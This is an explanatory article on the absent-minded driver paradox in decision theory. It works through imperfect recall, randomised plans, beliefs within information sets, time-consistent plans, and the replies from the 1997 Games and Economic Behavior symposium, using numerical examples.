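# The expected-utility paradox of choosing differently at indistinguishable decision points

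## Background: decision trees, information sets and forgetting

The expected-utility paradox of choosing differently at indistinguishable decision points is a problem in decision theory and game theory. A person works out the best plan for a task in which she may have to act more than once, knowing that she will be unable to tell some of the decision points apart. When she reaches one of these points, she has learned nothing unexpected and her preferences are the same, yet when she recalculates, a different plan has the higher expected utility. If she follows the new plan here and the old plan elsewhere, she chooses differently at points she cannot tell apart. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, gave the problem its best-known form, in which a driver cannot tell one highway exit from the next. Game theorists have disagreed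 ever since about whether the driver's reasoning contains a contradiction.

Much of the disagreement turns on a handful of definitions, and a very small example is enough to explain most of them.

### A tree with two tones

A caller rings an automated telephone line. The line plays a tone and later plays the same tone again. If she presses a key at the first tone, the line cuts her off. If she presses only at the second tone, she gets through. If she lets both tones pass, the line closes.

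A decision tree is a drawing of a problem like this one. It branches out from a starting point, and each place where the person must act is a decision node. The caller's tree has two decision nodes, one for each tone, and each has one branch for pressing and one for waiting. Trees can also contain chance nodes, where a die or the weather determines the next branch, with probabilities the person knows. A path from the start to an end is a complete course of events. Each end has a payoff, a number that measures how much the person wants it. For example, getting through could have a payoff of 1 and both failures 0.

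When a plan can end in several ways, its expected payoff is the sum of the payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Economists choose the payoff numbers so that a person prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected payoff, and they call this maximising expected utility. A plan's planning value is its expected payoff calculated before the first move.

A caller with a working memory waits, then presses, and collects 1. Now suppose that when she hears a tone, she cannot tell whether another came before it. The branches and payoffs are the same, but her information has changed. Game theorists represent this by joining the two nodes into an information set, which is a group of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart when she is at one of them. She knows which information set she is in but not which node she is at, though she can form a belief about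 the node. All the nodes in a set must offer the same actions, because otherwise she could use the available actions to tell them apart.

A plan (game theorists say strategy) assigns an action to every information set, and that action must be the same at every node in the set. The caller can therefore no longer plan to wait at the first tone and press at the second. Piccione and Rubinstein also exclude outside aids. If she could make a mark on a notepad after the first tone, she could tell the nodes apart, and it would be a different problem.

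### Fixed actions and two kinds of coin

If the forgetful caller settles on one action, both of her options are worth 0, because "always press" gets her cut off at the first tone and "always wait" leaves her with a closed line.

She can also toss a coin before she dials and use it to pick one of these fixed plans for the whole call. This is worth 0 too. In any decision tree, a coin tossed before the start cannot give someone deciding alone a higher expected payoff than the best fixed plan, because the result is an average of the fixed plans' expected payoffs.

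Or she can toss a fresh coin each time she hears a tone. To get through, she has to wait once and then press once. If each toss makes her wait with probability c (for "continue"), the chance of this is c × (1 − c), since the tosses are independent. A fair coin gives the highest chance, 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. A plan that attaches one lottery to the information set and draws it afresh at every visit is called a randomised plan (in the literature, a behavioural strategy). Halpern and Pass (2022) similarly observe in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* that a coin tossed before departure can never make the driver turn off at the second exit, while a fresh toss at each exit sometimes will.

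The gain from randomising comes entirely from the repeated visit. Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following a result from the 1950s, that if no path passes through an information set more than once, some fixed plan does at least as well as any randomised one. In such a tree the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities of the actions at any one set, so moving all the weight onto the best action there never lowers it. In the caller's tree c is multiplied by 1 − c, and the product is largest when c is 1/2. The payoffs in her example follow a construction in their proof that works for any tree with a repeated visit. It assigns 1 to an end that requires different actions on two visits to the same set, and 0 to every other end.

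### What an agent can forget

Perfect recall means, roughly, that the agent never loses information she once had. Piccione and Rubinstein define it exactly in terms of the agent's experience at a node, which is the list of information sets she has passed through and the actions she took there, ending with the set she is in now. She has perfect recall if her experience is the same at every node within each information set, and imperfect recall otherwise. The caller's experience is "tone" at the first tone and "tone, wait, tone" at the second. Both nodes are in the same information set, so her recall is imperfect.

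The caller does not know whether she has already acted. This is absentmindedness, the kind of imperfect recall in which one course of events passes through the same information set more than once. Other kinds of forgetting are milder. A person might set a safe to one of two codes in the evening and not remember which one when she has to enter it the next morning, so she has forgotten her own earlier move. Another person might see how a coin fell and forget it by the time it matters.

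The word "absentmindedness" suggests a bad memory, but Piccione and Rubinstein allow for other causes. A driver might picture every intersection perfectly and still fail to work out that this is the seventeenth. Battigalli and Generoso (2021), in *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, argue that information sets, as theorists usually draw them, mix the information a player receives with what she remembers, and they would describe the two separately. Harold Kuhn, who introduced perfect recall, described it as the rules of the game allowing a player to remember what she knew and did. Battigalli and Generoso reply that it is unclear how rules could stop anyone from remembering, since memory belongs to the player.

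An agent may also forget her plan, though theorists usually assume she knows which one she is following. With perfect recall she hardly needs to know, since she could work out a best plan again at each node and any of the best actions would do. Halpern and Pass point out that this fails under imperfect recall when several plans tie for best. For the owner of the safe, "set A, enter A" and "set B, enter B" are equally good, so if she has forgotten which one she chose, redoing the calculation won't tell her the code.

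### Beliefs inside an information set

To review her plan partway through, a person has to judge how likely she is to be at each node of the set. Piccione and Rubinstein mainly use the frequency belief, which weights each node by how often she would visit it if she followed the same plan many times over. For a node x,

belief in x = P(x) ÷ (the sum of P(y) over every node y in the information set),

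where P(x) is the probability that the plan, followed from the start, leads to x. The caller is certain to hear the first tone and hears the second with probability c. Her belief that she is at the first tone, written α, is therefore 1/(1 + c).

Suppose she uses a fair coin and makes 300 calls. She hears 300 first tones and waits at about half of them, so she also hears about 150 second tones. Two thirds of the 450 tones are first tones, which matches the formula's result of 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

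This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new information, only when there is no absentmindedness. Bayes' rule would divide the probability of a node by the probability of reaching the set. Without absentmindedness, every course of events passes through at most one node of the set, so the node probabilities add up to the probability of reaching it. For the caller they add up to 1 + c, or 3/2 with a fair coin, and no event has a probability of 3/2. The sum exceeds 1 because a call that reaches the second tone has also gone through the first, so it is counted twice. The sum is therefore the average number of tones per call. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves call the likeness to Bayes' formula "only notational".

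Genuine updating can give the same numbers if the time is treated as unknown, along with the course of events, and each moment has the same prior probability. The caller then assigns 1/2 to the moment of the first tone and 1/2 to the moment of the second, when she is still on the line with probability c. The probability that it is the first moment and she hears a tone is therefore 1/2, and the probability that it is the second and she hears one is c/2. When she hears a tone, her probability that it is the first is again 1/(1 + c). This calculation assumes that the two moments are equally likely beforehand, which does not follow from the tree.

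Besides the frequency belief, Piccione and Rubinstein also find reasonable a path-based belief, which assigns a probability to each whole course of events and then splits it among the visits on that course. Halpern and Pass, who want to judge plans from the standpoint of the start, do not rescale at all. For the driver's best plan, the frequency belief gives 3/5 and 2/5, while they keep 1 and 2/3, which they read as the chances of reaching each exit at some point in the trip. These can add up to more than 1 because the driver may reach both exits on the same trip. However, they do not tell him how likely he is to be at each exit now, which he needs to know if he wants to recalculate on the road.

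### Why a good plan normally stays good

People often abandon good plans, usually because their tastes have changed or they have learned something the plan didn't allow for. If neither happens, they should have no reason to reconsider, and this is a theorem for decision makers with perfect recall.

A plan is time-consistent if, at every information set it reaches, no switch from that point on would raise the expected payoff, given the frequency beliefs there. Piccione and Rubinstein cite as well known the result that, with perfect recall, a plan is best at the start if and only if it is time-consistent. A plan that is best at the start stays best because, for any information set it reaches, the planning value is the sum of two parts, one from paths that miss the set and one from paths that go through it. Suppose the agent reaches the set with probability 0.4 and finds that a switch would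 add 5 to her expected payoff from then on. Including the switch in the original plan would have raised the planning value by 0.4 × 5 = 2, so the original plan was not the best one.

Two steps in this argument depend on memory. One is that each path through the set passes through only one of its nodes. This fails under absentmindedness, because a path can pass through the set twice, and changing the agent's rule for choosing there then also changes how often the agent returns to it.

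The other is that she could have written the switch into the plan beforehand without affecting anything else. With perfect recall she could, because at any later information set she remembers having come this way, so the changed instructions apply only on paths that did. If she has forgotten which way she came, a later information set may contain some nodes that come after the switch and others that do not. The plan must give the same instruction at all of them, so a change that helps on one route can do harm on another.

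The equivalence does not require perfect recall. Piccione and Rubinstein show that it also holds if no path visits an information set twice and if, whenever a chance event separates two nodes in the same set, the agent has passed through the same information sets on the way to both. The owner of the safe meets these conditions. No chance event separates the nodes she confuses, and her best plan remains best however much of the code she forgets, provided she still knows the plan. For games with several players, Kline's *Imperfect recall and the relationships between solution concepts in extensive games* (2005) identifies conditions weaker than perfect recall under which the usual relations between kinds of equilibrium hold.

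### From Kuhn to the 1997 symposium

Kuhn distinguished perfect from imperfect recall in his 1953 paper "Extensive Games and the Problem of Information". Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021) recount in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* that he divided each player's moves into information sets and required that no two moves in a set lie on the same course of play, which ruled out absentmindedness by definition. He also proved that a player with perfect recall can randomize separately at each information set and get the same odds as from any random choice of a complete plan before the game. In 1957 John Isbell dropped Kuhn's requirement. Hillas and Kvasov, in *Backward Induction in Games Without Perfect Recall*, trace the wider class of games from Isbell, who called them nonlinear, through a 1988 paper by Steve Alpern to Piccione and Rubinstein, who named absentmindedness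 and made it famous. Most game theorists neglected imperfect recall in the intervening years.

Isbell interpreted the decision maker in his definition as an organisation of many people with the same interests, who act at different times on instructions they receive in advance. Together, the instructions are the plan. Such an organisation can have imperfect recall even if nobody in it has a poor memory, either because headquarters must keep the instructions simple or because the people in the field cannot talk to one another. This interpretation makes it much easier to see why anyone would study imperfect recall, but it does not settle what the members can do once the plan is under way. They can sometimes communicate a decision even when they cannot communicate the information behind it. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) imagine an officer who can see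 the enemy but cannot describe the position to the officer in charge of the artillery, though he may still be able to send word to open fire.

That paper closed a symposium in the July 1997 issue of *Games and Economic Behavior*, which opened with Piccione and Rubinstein's original article and included replies from several leading theorists. In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry granted that the considerations before and during the trip differ, but denied that there was any paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein answered that the tree doesn't specify whether there is a planning stage, whether the agent can choose when to decide, whether she can change her plan on the way and then change it again, or whether she has a coin to toss. These details affect what the driver should do, though they wouldn't if she had perfect recall. Piccione and Rubinstein ended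 the symposium by admitting that they were still confused about how to resolve the driver's case.

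## A driver who cannot tell two exits apart

The driver in Piccione and Rubinstein's example sits in a bar late at night, planning his trip home. To get home, he has to take the highway and turn off at the second exit, which gives him a payoff of 4. The first exit leads into a disastrous area and has a payoff of 0. If he passes both exits, he cannot turn back and must spend the night in a motel at the end of the highway, for a payoff of 1. He is absentminded and knows it, so at either exit he will be unable to tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one.

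At each exit the driver can turn off or continue, so his decision tree has the same shape as the forgetful caller's, with two decision nodes in one information set. Only the payoffs differ. The caller gets nothing if she lets both tones pass, but the driver can always reach the motel by continuing at both exits.

### Without a coin

If the driver has no coin to flip, he can choose between two plans. If he always exits, he leaves the highway at the first junction and gets a payoff of 0. If he always continues, he ends up at the motel and gets 1. Neither plan gets him home, so in the bar he decides to continue, and his planning value is 1.

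Then he comes to a junction. His plan takes him past both junctions on every trip, so his frequency belief is 1/2 for each. If he exits now, he has an even chance of getting 0 or 4, which is worth 2. If he continues, he ends up at the motel and gets 1, whichever junction he is at. Exiting now looks twice as good as the plan he made in the bar, although all that has happened since is that he has reached a junction, as he knew he would.

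If he thinks a little longer, he changes his mind again. He gave each junction a probability of 1/2 because he planned to continue. But if this reasoning makes him exit now, it would also have made him exit at the first junction, and he would never have reached the second. So he must be at the first junction, where exiting is worth 0 and continuing is worth 1, and he should continue. But a driver who continues at every junction is as likely to be at the second as at the first, so exiting looks better again.

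Aumann, Hart and Perry had speculated that Piccione and Rubinstein would agree that this coinless version is not particularly interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein disagreed, replying that the paradox is fully present in this version. They argued that rational choice is always choice from a given set of alternatives, and saw no reason why that set has to include a coin. The conflict also remains when a coin gives the driver a continuous range of options, so it does not depend on his having only two.

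### The best coin and the better coin

Suppose the driver has a coin for every possible bias and tosses one afresh at each junction, continuing with probability c. He takes the first exit with probability 1 − c, for 0. He gets home with probability c × (1 − c), for 4. He ends up at the motel with probability c², for 1. Adding these up,

planning value = 4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c².

Flipping a fair coin at each junction gives him an expected value of 1.25, which is more than the motel is worth. The planning value has slope 4 − 6c, so it is highest at c = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. His best plan is therefore to exit with probability 1/3 at each junction. Over 900 trips, he could expect to take the first exit 300 times, get home 200 times and sleep at the motel 400 times, for a total value of 1,200.

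On those 900 trips he meets the first junction 900 times and the second 600 times. So when he is at a junction, his belief α that it is the first is 900/1,500, or 3/5.

He can now work out what any coin is worth from where he is. If he is at the first junction, the whole trip is still ahead, so a coin is worth what it was worth in the bar, 4c − 3c². If he is at the second junction, only one choice remains. He gets 4 if he exits and 1 if he continues, which comes to 4(1 − c) + c, or 4 − 3c. Weighting the two cases by his belief,

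junction value = α(4c − 3c²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3c).

With α = 3/5 this simplifies to 1.6 + 1.2c − 1.8c². His original plan, c = 2/3, is now worth 1.6, more than the 4/3 he expected in the bar, although he hasn't changed it. The maximum is 1.8, at c = 1/3. So he should apparently exit with probability 2/3, twice the probability he planned.

Exiting for certain, by contrast, would gain him nothing, because at c = 0 the junction value is 1.6, the same as for the original plan. Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, describe the driver as tempted to leave the highway with probability 1, but by this formula he is tempted to keep randomizing, with different odds.

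If he gives in to it, he does badly. He meets the first junction on every trip, and if he makes the calculation there, he will continue with probability 1/3 from the start. The planning value of c = 1/3 is 4/3 − 1/3 = 1. The switch seemed to be worth an extra 0.2, but it lowers his average by 1/3 of a point per trip, to what he would get by always driving to the motel.

The same result occurs without the motel. In a blog post also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Steve Landsburg (2010) puts man-eating dinosaurs at the end of both wrong roads, so that only getting home is worth anything. These are the caller's payoffs, so a fair coin is again best and gets the driver home with probability 1/4. If he recalculates at a junction in the same kind of way as before, he continues with probability only 1/4 and gets home 3/16 of the time. Landsburg remarks that the driver would have done better if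 he had not been smart enough to recalculate.

### Where the extra payoff comes from

The apparent gain of 0.2 comes entirely from the possibility that the driver is at the second junction. If he is at the first, switching from 2/3 to 1/3 lowers his expected payoff from 4/3 to 1. If he is at the second, the switch raises it from 2 to 3. He weights the loss of 1/3 by 3/5 and the gain of 1 by 2/5, which gives −0.2 and +0.4, for a net gain of 0.2.

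The weight of 2/5 is the share of second junctions among all the junctions he meets when he follows the old plan. In the part of the calculation where he is at the second junction, he has passed the first by tossing the coin with c = 2/3 and is about to toss the one with c = 1/3, so he is making different decisions at two points that look the same to him.

No plan for this tree can do that, because a plan must give the same lottery at every node of an information set. A driver who could toss the first coin at the first junction and the second coin at the second would average 2/3 × 3 = 2 points per trip, well above the best permitted plan's 4/3. Halpern and Pass sometimes use "strategy" for a rule that treats two nodes of one information set differently, which they acknowledge is an abuse of notation.

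The junction value of 1.8 relies on every 900 trips producing 600 visits to the second junction, each worth 3 points with the new coin. But a driver who is already using the new coin at the first junction reaches the second on only 300 of those trips. At 3 points each, those visits yield 900 points for the 900 trips.

The calculation is therefore sound for a driver who might have passed a junction without reconsidering. Whether such a driver exists depends on what makes him reconsider and what he remembers. Halpern and Pass point out that an agent who always knows which plan she is using, and may change it along the way, can end up knowing different things at two nodes of the same information set. Suppose the driver switches plans at the first junction and still remembers the switch at the second. He will be following a plan he did not make in the bar, so he can conclude that this is the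 second junction and should turn off to go home. The problem stays as Piccione and Rubinstein describe it only if he forgets both the first junction and the switch.

### A belief that moves with the plan

Suppose the driver would have reconsidered at the first junction too. Then he would have used the new coin there, so 3/5 is the wrong belief. With c = 1/3 he reaches the second junction on only a third of his trips, so α is 1/(1 + 1/3), or 3/4, and he has to calculate again with that value.

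For any fixed α, the slope of the junction value is α(4 − 6c) − 3(1 − α). Setting this to zero gives the best coin for that belief:

c = (7α − 3) ÷ 6α.

With α = 3/4, the best coin is c = 1/2. But if he would have tossed that coin earlier, α is 2/3 and the best coin is c = 5/12, which changes α again. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, describes a loop of this sort, in which the driver can't find the best coin without first working out which coin he would choose at a junction, which is what he is trying to find.

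Unlike the loop without a coin, this one settles down. The belief that goes with a coin c is α = 1/(1 + c), and putting this into the formula above shows that a driver who assumes he has been using c will prefer

2/3 − c/2.

The driver's probability of continuing moves from 2/3 to 1/3, then to 1/2, 5/12 and 11/24, overshooting by half as much each time. The sequence converges to 4/9, the only value the rule leaves unchanged and therefore his only time-consistent plan. If he continues with probability 4/9, he assigns probability 9/13 to being at the first junction, and given that belief, his best choice is again c = 4/9.

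The time-consistent plan has a planning value of 32/27, or about 1.19, compared with 36/27 for the best plan. The driver will never want to revise it, but he scores about 0.15 points less per trip on average. He has only one optimal plan and only one time-consistent plan, and they are different. At a junction, he would keep to the optimal plan only if he were certain that he was at the first one (the formula gives c = 2/3 only when α = 1). Piccione and Rubinstein consider that an unreasonable belief for someone who has planned to pass the first junction two times out of three.

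They also warn against reading too much into the word "consistent". Under their definition, a rule is consistent if no other rule for the rest of the trip would look better from a junction. This assumes that the driver could hold himself to a new rule if he came to another junction. They say it would be naive of him to expect that if he knows he will be free to revise again there.

A reader commenting on Landsburg's post noticed that a driver who foresees his own revision can exploit it. In Piccione and Rubinstein's version, the driver adopts the plan "always exit" while still in the bar. At a junction, he infers from this plan that he must be at the first, so he switches to the best coin for someone there, c = 2/3. If he continues to the second junction, he has forgotten the switch, so he wrongly makes the same inference and tosses the same coin. His expected payoff is the full 4/3. This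 works only if he revises exactly once at each junction and never asks how his revision affects his belief.

Schwarz objects to another step in the calculation. Piccione and Rubinstein hold α fixed while they compare coins, and he considers this a mistake, because the driver's choice of coin is itself evidence about which coin he tossed earlier. If α moves along with c, both terms of the junction value come to (4c − 3c²)/(1 + c), and their sum is

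2(4c − 3c²) ÷ (1 + c).

This peaks at about c = 0.53, where it equals 1.67. The formula gives the driver's average payoff per junction visited. A trip that ends at home or at the motel passes two junctions, so its payoff counts twice in the numerator, and the denominator, 1 + c, is the average number of junctions per trip. The driver is now maximising this average, whereas in the bar he was maximising his average payoff per trip, and the same coin need not be best for both.

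| Probability of continuing | Probability of exiting | How the driver arrives at it | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1/3 | Best plan in the bar | 4/3, about 1.33 |
| about 0.53 | about 0.47 | Best average per junction visited | about 1.28 |
| 4/9 | 5/9 | Only time-consistent plan | 32/27, about 1.19 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | One revision of the best plan | 1 |

Replacing the frequency belief with the path-based belief does not alone solve the problem. Under the best plan, c = 2/3, the path-based belief that the driver is at the first junction is 2/3, and he then prefers c = 5/12. Schwarz starts from the same belief but also adjusts the odds of the coin. With both changes, the junction value of every coin equals its planning value, so 2/3 is best in both cases. But this requires a strange belief about coins. If the driver learns that he is at the first junction and is about to toss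 a fair coin, he must give only a 1/3 chance to the result that sends him on, and it is hard to see why anyone should believe that about a coin he has not yet tossed. Schwarz's 2008 text is a draft. Its published successor, *Lost memories and useless coins* (2015), is more guarded. In that paper, the answer depends both on the rule for beliefs and on whether the driver treats his present choice as evidence about his other choice or counts only what it causes. All four combinations give different solutions.

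### Two principles that part company

Piccione and Rubinstein trace the conflict to two principles. The first is that a person who has chosen the best plan does not have to check it again when carrying it out, unless her information or tastes have changed. The second is that a person should always maximise her expected payoff given what she believes at the time. With perfect recall, the two principles lead to the same actions. They lead to different actions for the driver, who would toss the coin he chose in the bar under the first principle but look for another under the second.

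The driver has neither of the usual reasons for abandoning a plan, which are a change in preferences and new information. His preferences stay the same, and the only event between planning and acting is his arrival at an exit, which he was certain would happen.

Milano and Perea argue that the driver does learn something when he sees a junction. They divide the trip into two periods and describe his situation by his eventual destination and the period he is in, which gives six combinations. When he sees a junction, he can rule out the one in which he has taken the first exit and is now in the second period. If both periods are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule then gives the frequency belief, as it did for the caller, and the best coin is c = 0.53, as in Schwarz's calculation. On this view, the driver's problem on the road differs from his problem in the bar, so he should not be surprised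 that the answers differ.

Under the plan c = 2/3, seeing a junction raises the driver's probability of ending up at home or at the motel from 2/3 to 4/5, even though he sees a junction on every trip, including those that end in the disastrous area. He learns something about the time, but nothing that distinguishes one trip from another. This may well explain why the two calculations differ, but if he acts on the second one, he still averages about 1.28 per trip when he could have had 1.33.

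Wlodek Rabinowicz, whose argument Milano and Perea summarise, says the change is instead in whether the driver thinks he can still carry out his whole plan. In the bar, he can still follow it at both junctions. On the road, he realises that he may already be at the second, in which case he can no longer carry out all of it. So his state of mind has changed even if he has received no information from outside. However, the same change happens to anyone partway through a plan, including people with good memories, who are not tempted to deviate.

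Piccione and Rubinstein favour the principle of commitment to the plan that was best at the start, which they call "obviously the normative rule of behavior". They are puzzled by how a driver who maximises expected payoff at the junction could follow it.

### States that depend on acts

One way to resolve the paradox is to say that the second principle does not apply here. The standard justification for maximising expected utility comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In his theory, a person chooses among acts without knowing which state of the world is true, and the states must be independent of the acts. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can use "rain" and "no rain" as her states because the umbrella does not affect the weather.

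"I am at the second junction" is not a state of this kind because, as Piccione and Rubinstein point out, it depends on what the driver did at the first junction and, since the same rule governs both, on what he does at the second. If he adopts the rule "always exit", he never reaches the second junction. He therefore can't fix the probabilities of the two junctions before comparing coins, as the junction value with a constant α requires. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest, without committing themselves, that one might resolve the paradox by giving up expected-payoff maximisation at any information set where the agent's own actions affect the probabilities of the nodes. The driver would then keep the plan he made in the bar, but he would have no way to judge a plan once on the road, which he would need if he had set off without one.

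Milano and Perea add that Savage's states must exclude one another, and the two junctions do not, since anyone who reaches the second has also reached the first. They restate the problem so that it meets both conditions. In their version, being absentminded at an exit means driving past it without noticing, whatever one had planned. The driver doesn't know whether he will do this at neither exit, only the first, only the second or both, and his plan doesn't affect which happens. If he plans to continue, he reaches the motel and gets 1. If he plans to exit, he gets home when he misses only the first exit and reaches the motel when he misses both, so the plan is worth 4 times the probability of missing only the first exit plus the probability of missing both.

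When the driver in Milano and Perea's model notices an exit, he can rule out having missed both. This lowers the value of the two plans by the same amount before he rescales his probabilities, so the plan that was better in the bar is still better on the road. The model removes the conflict by changing the original problem, as Milano and Perea acknowledge when they call it a reformulation. Piccione and Rubinstein's driver sees every junction he reaches but cannot tell which one it is.

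### A program with a prompt

In their reply to the symposium, Piccione and Rubinstein restate the conflict using an imagined computer program that works out the rational plan for any problem of the driver's type. The program takes the three payoffs as input and outputs a lottery between exiting and continuing. The driver runs it at every junction, and a prompt appears after the output. He can type Y to have the program carry out its lottery, or N to erase it and install another program that will continue with some stated probability c at this junction and at any later one.

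If the program really computes the rational plan, it seems that the driver should type Y whatever the value of c. But typing N can have the higher expected utility. Suppose the program outputs the optimal plan, which is to continue with probability 2/3, and the driver believes that he typed Y at any earlier junction. Then α is 3/5, and typing Y is worth 1.6. Typing N is worth 1.6 + 1.2c − 1.8c², which is more than 1.6 for every c between 0 and 2/3.

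He would accept some very bad programs. For example, a program that continues one time in ten has a junction value of about 1.70, so he would type N and install it. If he installed it at the first junction on every trip, his average payoff would be 0.37.

The time-consistent output, to exit with probability 5/9, is the only one that the driver would never want to replace. (The printed reply gives 5/9 as the probability of continuing, but it is the probability of exiting in both the original article and the algebra.) That he would never replace it doesn't prove that a rational program should produce it. Piccione and Rubinstein note that it is easy to design a test that the 5/9 plan fails. One way is to move the prompt to the bar, where the driver would compare planning values and replace the 5/9 plan with any program that continues with a probability between 4/9 and 8/9. Each plan passes the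 test if the prompt comes where the driver would have chosen that plan.

### Grounds for taking other plans seriously

Most replies in the symposium defended exiting with probability 1/3, often by assuming that the driver can change only what he does at the present junction. Piccione and Rubinstein cite Ken Binmore and Barton Lipman, who argued that a different plan is reasonable.

Lipman (1997), in *More Absentmindedness*, objects to the assumption that theorists have only "one true way" to represent how a forgetful agent sees her situation. A tree specifies what the driver can and cannot distinguish, but not what he thinks he is choosing when he stands at a junction. Lipman describes a driver who assumes that whatever plan he picks will apply now and at any later junction. This is natural to assume if he knows that he will be in exactly the same situation again, with the same reasons. The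 only plan such a driver can settle on is to exit with probability 5/9. Piccione and Rubinstein agree, and see no reason to rule out in advance that a person might consider changing her plan beyond the present moment.

Binmore argues that theorists have not yet described the reasoner. What a rational driver would conclude at a junction depends on the procedure he uses to reach conclusions, including what he assumes about the results of that procedure on other occasions. Until there are satisfactory models of players as algorithms, Binmore writes, the right way or ways to proceed "will remain mysterious". The program with the prompt is a small step towards such a model. It gives Binmore's view some support, because the driver's answer changes with details missing from the tree, such as where the prompt appears and what he thinks he typed before.

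Under either argument, the 5/9 plan still earns about 1,067 points over 900 trips, while the optimal plan earns 1,200. Both sides can calculate this. Lipman and Binmore ask what a driver can coherently think once he is on the road, where knowing from his calculations in the bar that the optimal plan has a higher average doesn't help him decide which of his assumptions about the other junction to give up.

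## Reconsideration set off by an outside process

In the calculations so far, the driver has started to recalculate on reaching a junction, although nothing in the tree causes him to. The cause matters because it determines where he can be when he starts. If he always starts at the first junction, he never has to evaluate a new coin from the second, but he does if something can prompt him to start at the second without having prompted him at the first.

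A reconsideration trigger is an event outside the driver's plan that lets him revise the plan at some junction. For example, a sleeping passenger might wake up and ask whether he is sure of the way. By the end of the 1997 symposium, Piccione and Rubinstein counted the circumstances that make an agent reassess her plan among the details that everybody recognised as crucial. The driver's decision tree does not specify these circumstances.

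### When the sight of a junction is the cause

Suppose that only what the driver sees can make him reconsider. The two junctions look the same to him, so anything that would make him reconsider at the second would already have done so at the first. He therefore reconsiders at the first junction or not at all. A coin he picks there governs the whole trip, just as in the bar, so α is 1 and the plan stands.

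In *On ambiguities in the interpretation of game trees*, Halpern (1997) built a consistency test on this idea. As Piccione and Rubinstein describe it, an agent reviews her plan only the first time she reaches an information set, and she believes during the review that this is the first time. Halpern identified a class of problems, including the driver's, in which a plan passes the test exactly when it is best when judged at the start.

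Halpern defined the upper frontier of an information set, in any tree, as the nodes that no other node in the set precedes. The driver's upper frontier is the first junction alone. If the highway forked at the start into two roads with two junctions each, and all four junctions looked the same, the upper frontier would contain the first junction on each road. If no path passes through an information set twice, the set is its own upper frontier, so the two differ only under absentmindedness.

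Halpern and Pass value a change of plan from the upper frontier of the information set, which consists of the first node in the set that each trip reaches. They do not count the second junction separately, because every trip that reaches it has already been counted at the first.

Piccione and Rubinstein found the first-visit assumption hard to make sense of, though they could think of one justification. If the driver notices that he wants to change his plan, he might infer that he is at the first junction, since he would have made the change at the earliest opportunity. But he should also draw an inference when he does not want to change. If he confirms the plan now, he would have confirmed it at the first junction too, and two times out of three he would have driven on. So it is unclear why confirming the plan should rule out being at the second junction.

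Their question leads to another loop. The driver assumes he is at the first junction and finds that his plan is best. He then realises that he may have reasoned the same way at the previous junction, so his probability of being at the first junction returns to 3/5. With that belief he prefers c = 1/3. But if he wants to change, he must be at the first junction, where he should not change.

The first-visit view is easier to defend as a way of choosing a policy than as a belief about where one is. A driver who asks, "What should I do whenever I see a junction?" is comparing whole trips, which begin at the first junction whether or not he is there now. Halpern and Pass (2018) come close to conceding this in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, where they write that the beliefs in their analysis arguably still have the flavour of a judgement made in advance. Anyone who wants the probability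 of being at a node, given that one is at the information set, needs to specify more carefully when the agent reconsiders. If the information set alone determines this, Halpern and Pass think their analysis is reasonable. Otherwise, they need a model of what triggers reconsideration.

### A trigger that can miss the first junction

Halpern and Pass conclude that Piccione and Rubinstein must instead be assuming that the driver reconsiders from time to time, prompted by something that does not depend on the information set. They make this assumption explicit with a new tree, which they call a reconsideration game, that leaves reconsideration to chance.

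Before the driver acts at the first junction, he gets a prompt with probability ε and may choose a new coin to toss. Otherwise, he tosses his ordinary coin. If the ordinary coin sends him on, he again has probability ε of getting a prompt before he acts at the second junction. If he got a prompt at the first junction and drove on, he tosses the new coin again at the second and gets no further prompt, so he can reconsider at most once per trip.

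The driver still cannot tell the junctions apart, but he does know whether he has had a prompt. The new tree therefore has two information sets, one for junctions where he has had no prompt yet and one for junctions where he is getting a prompt or has had one already. He can plan a different coin for each. Let c be the probability of continuing with the ordinary coin and d the probability with the new one. The planning value is

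ε(4d − 3d²) + (1 − ε)c[ε(4 − 3d) + (1 − ε)(4 − 3c)].

The first term covers the case where the driver is prompted at the first junction and uses the new coin for the whole trip. The second covers the case where he gets no prompt there, tosses the ordinary coin, and continues to the second junction, where he tosses the new coin with probability ε and the ordinary one otherwise.

Setting the slope for d to zero gives d = 2/3 − (1 − ε)c/2. For small ε this is close to 2/3 − c/2, the rule the driver followed when he recalculated on the road, but here it is part of a plan made in the bar. Setting the slope for c to zero gives c = (4 − 3εd) ÷ [6(1 − ε)].

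With ε = 0.1, the solution is c ≈ 0.722 and d ≈ 0.342. Over 1,000 trips, the driver gets a prompt at the first junction 100 times, and those trips earn about 102 points in total. On the other 900 trips he tosses the ordinary coin. He turns off at the first exit on about 250 of them, earning nothing, and continues on about 650. He then gets a prompt at the second junction on 65 trips, which earn about 193 points, and no prompt on the remaining 585, which earn about 1,073. The average is about 1.368 points per trip, more than the 4/3 that the best plan earns in the original tree.

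| Probability of a prompt, ε | Continues without a prompt, c | Continues after a prompt, d | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.722 | 0.342 | 1.368 |
| 0.25 | 0.830 | 0.356 | 1.422 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.417 | 1.510 |
| 1 | never used | 0.667 | 1.333 |

The extra payoff comes from the prompt, a signal that lets the driver act differently at the two junctions. If he gets the prompt only at the second junction, he first tosses the coin that favours continuing and then the one that favours exiting. The opposite order would hurt him, but it cannot occur because he keeps the new coin once he has it. If ε is 1, the prompt comes at the first junction on every trip, so it no longer distinguishes the junctions. He is then back in Halpern's first-visit case, with c = 2/3 under another name.

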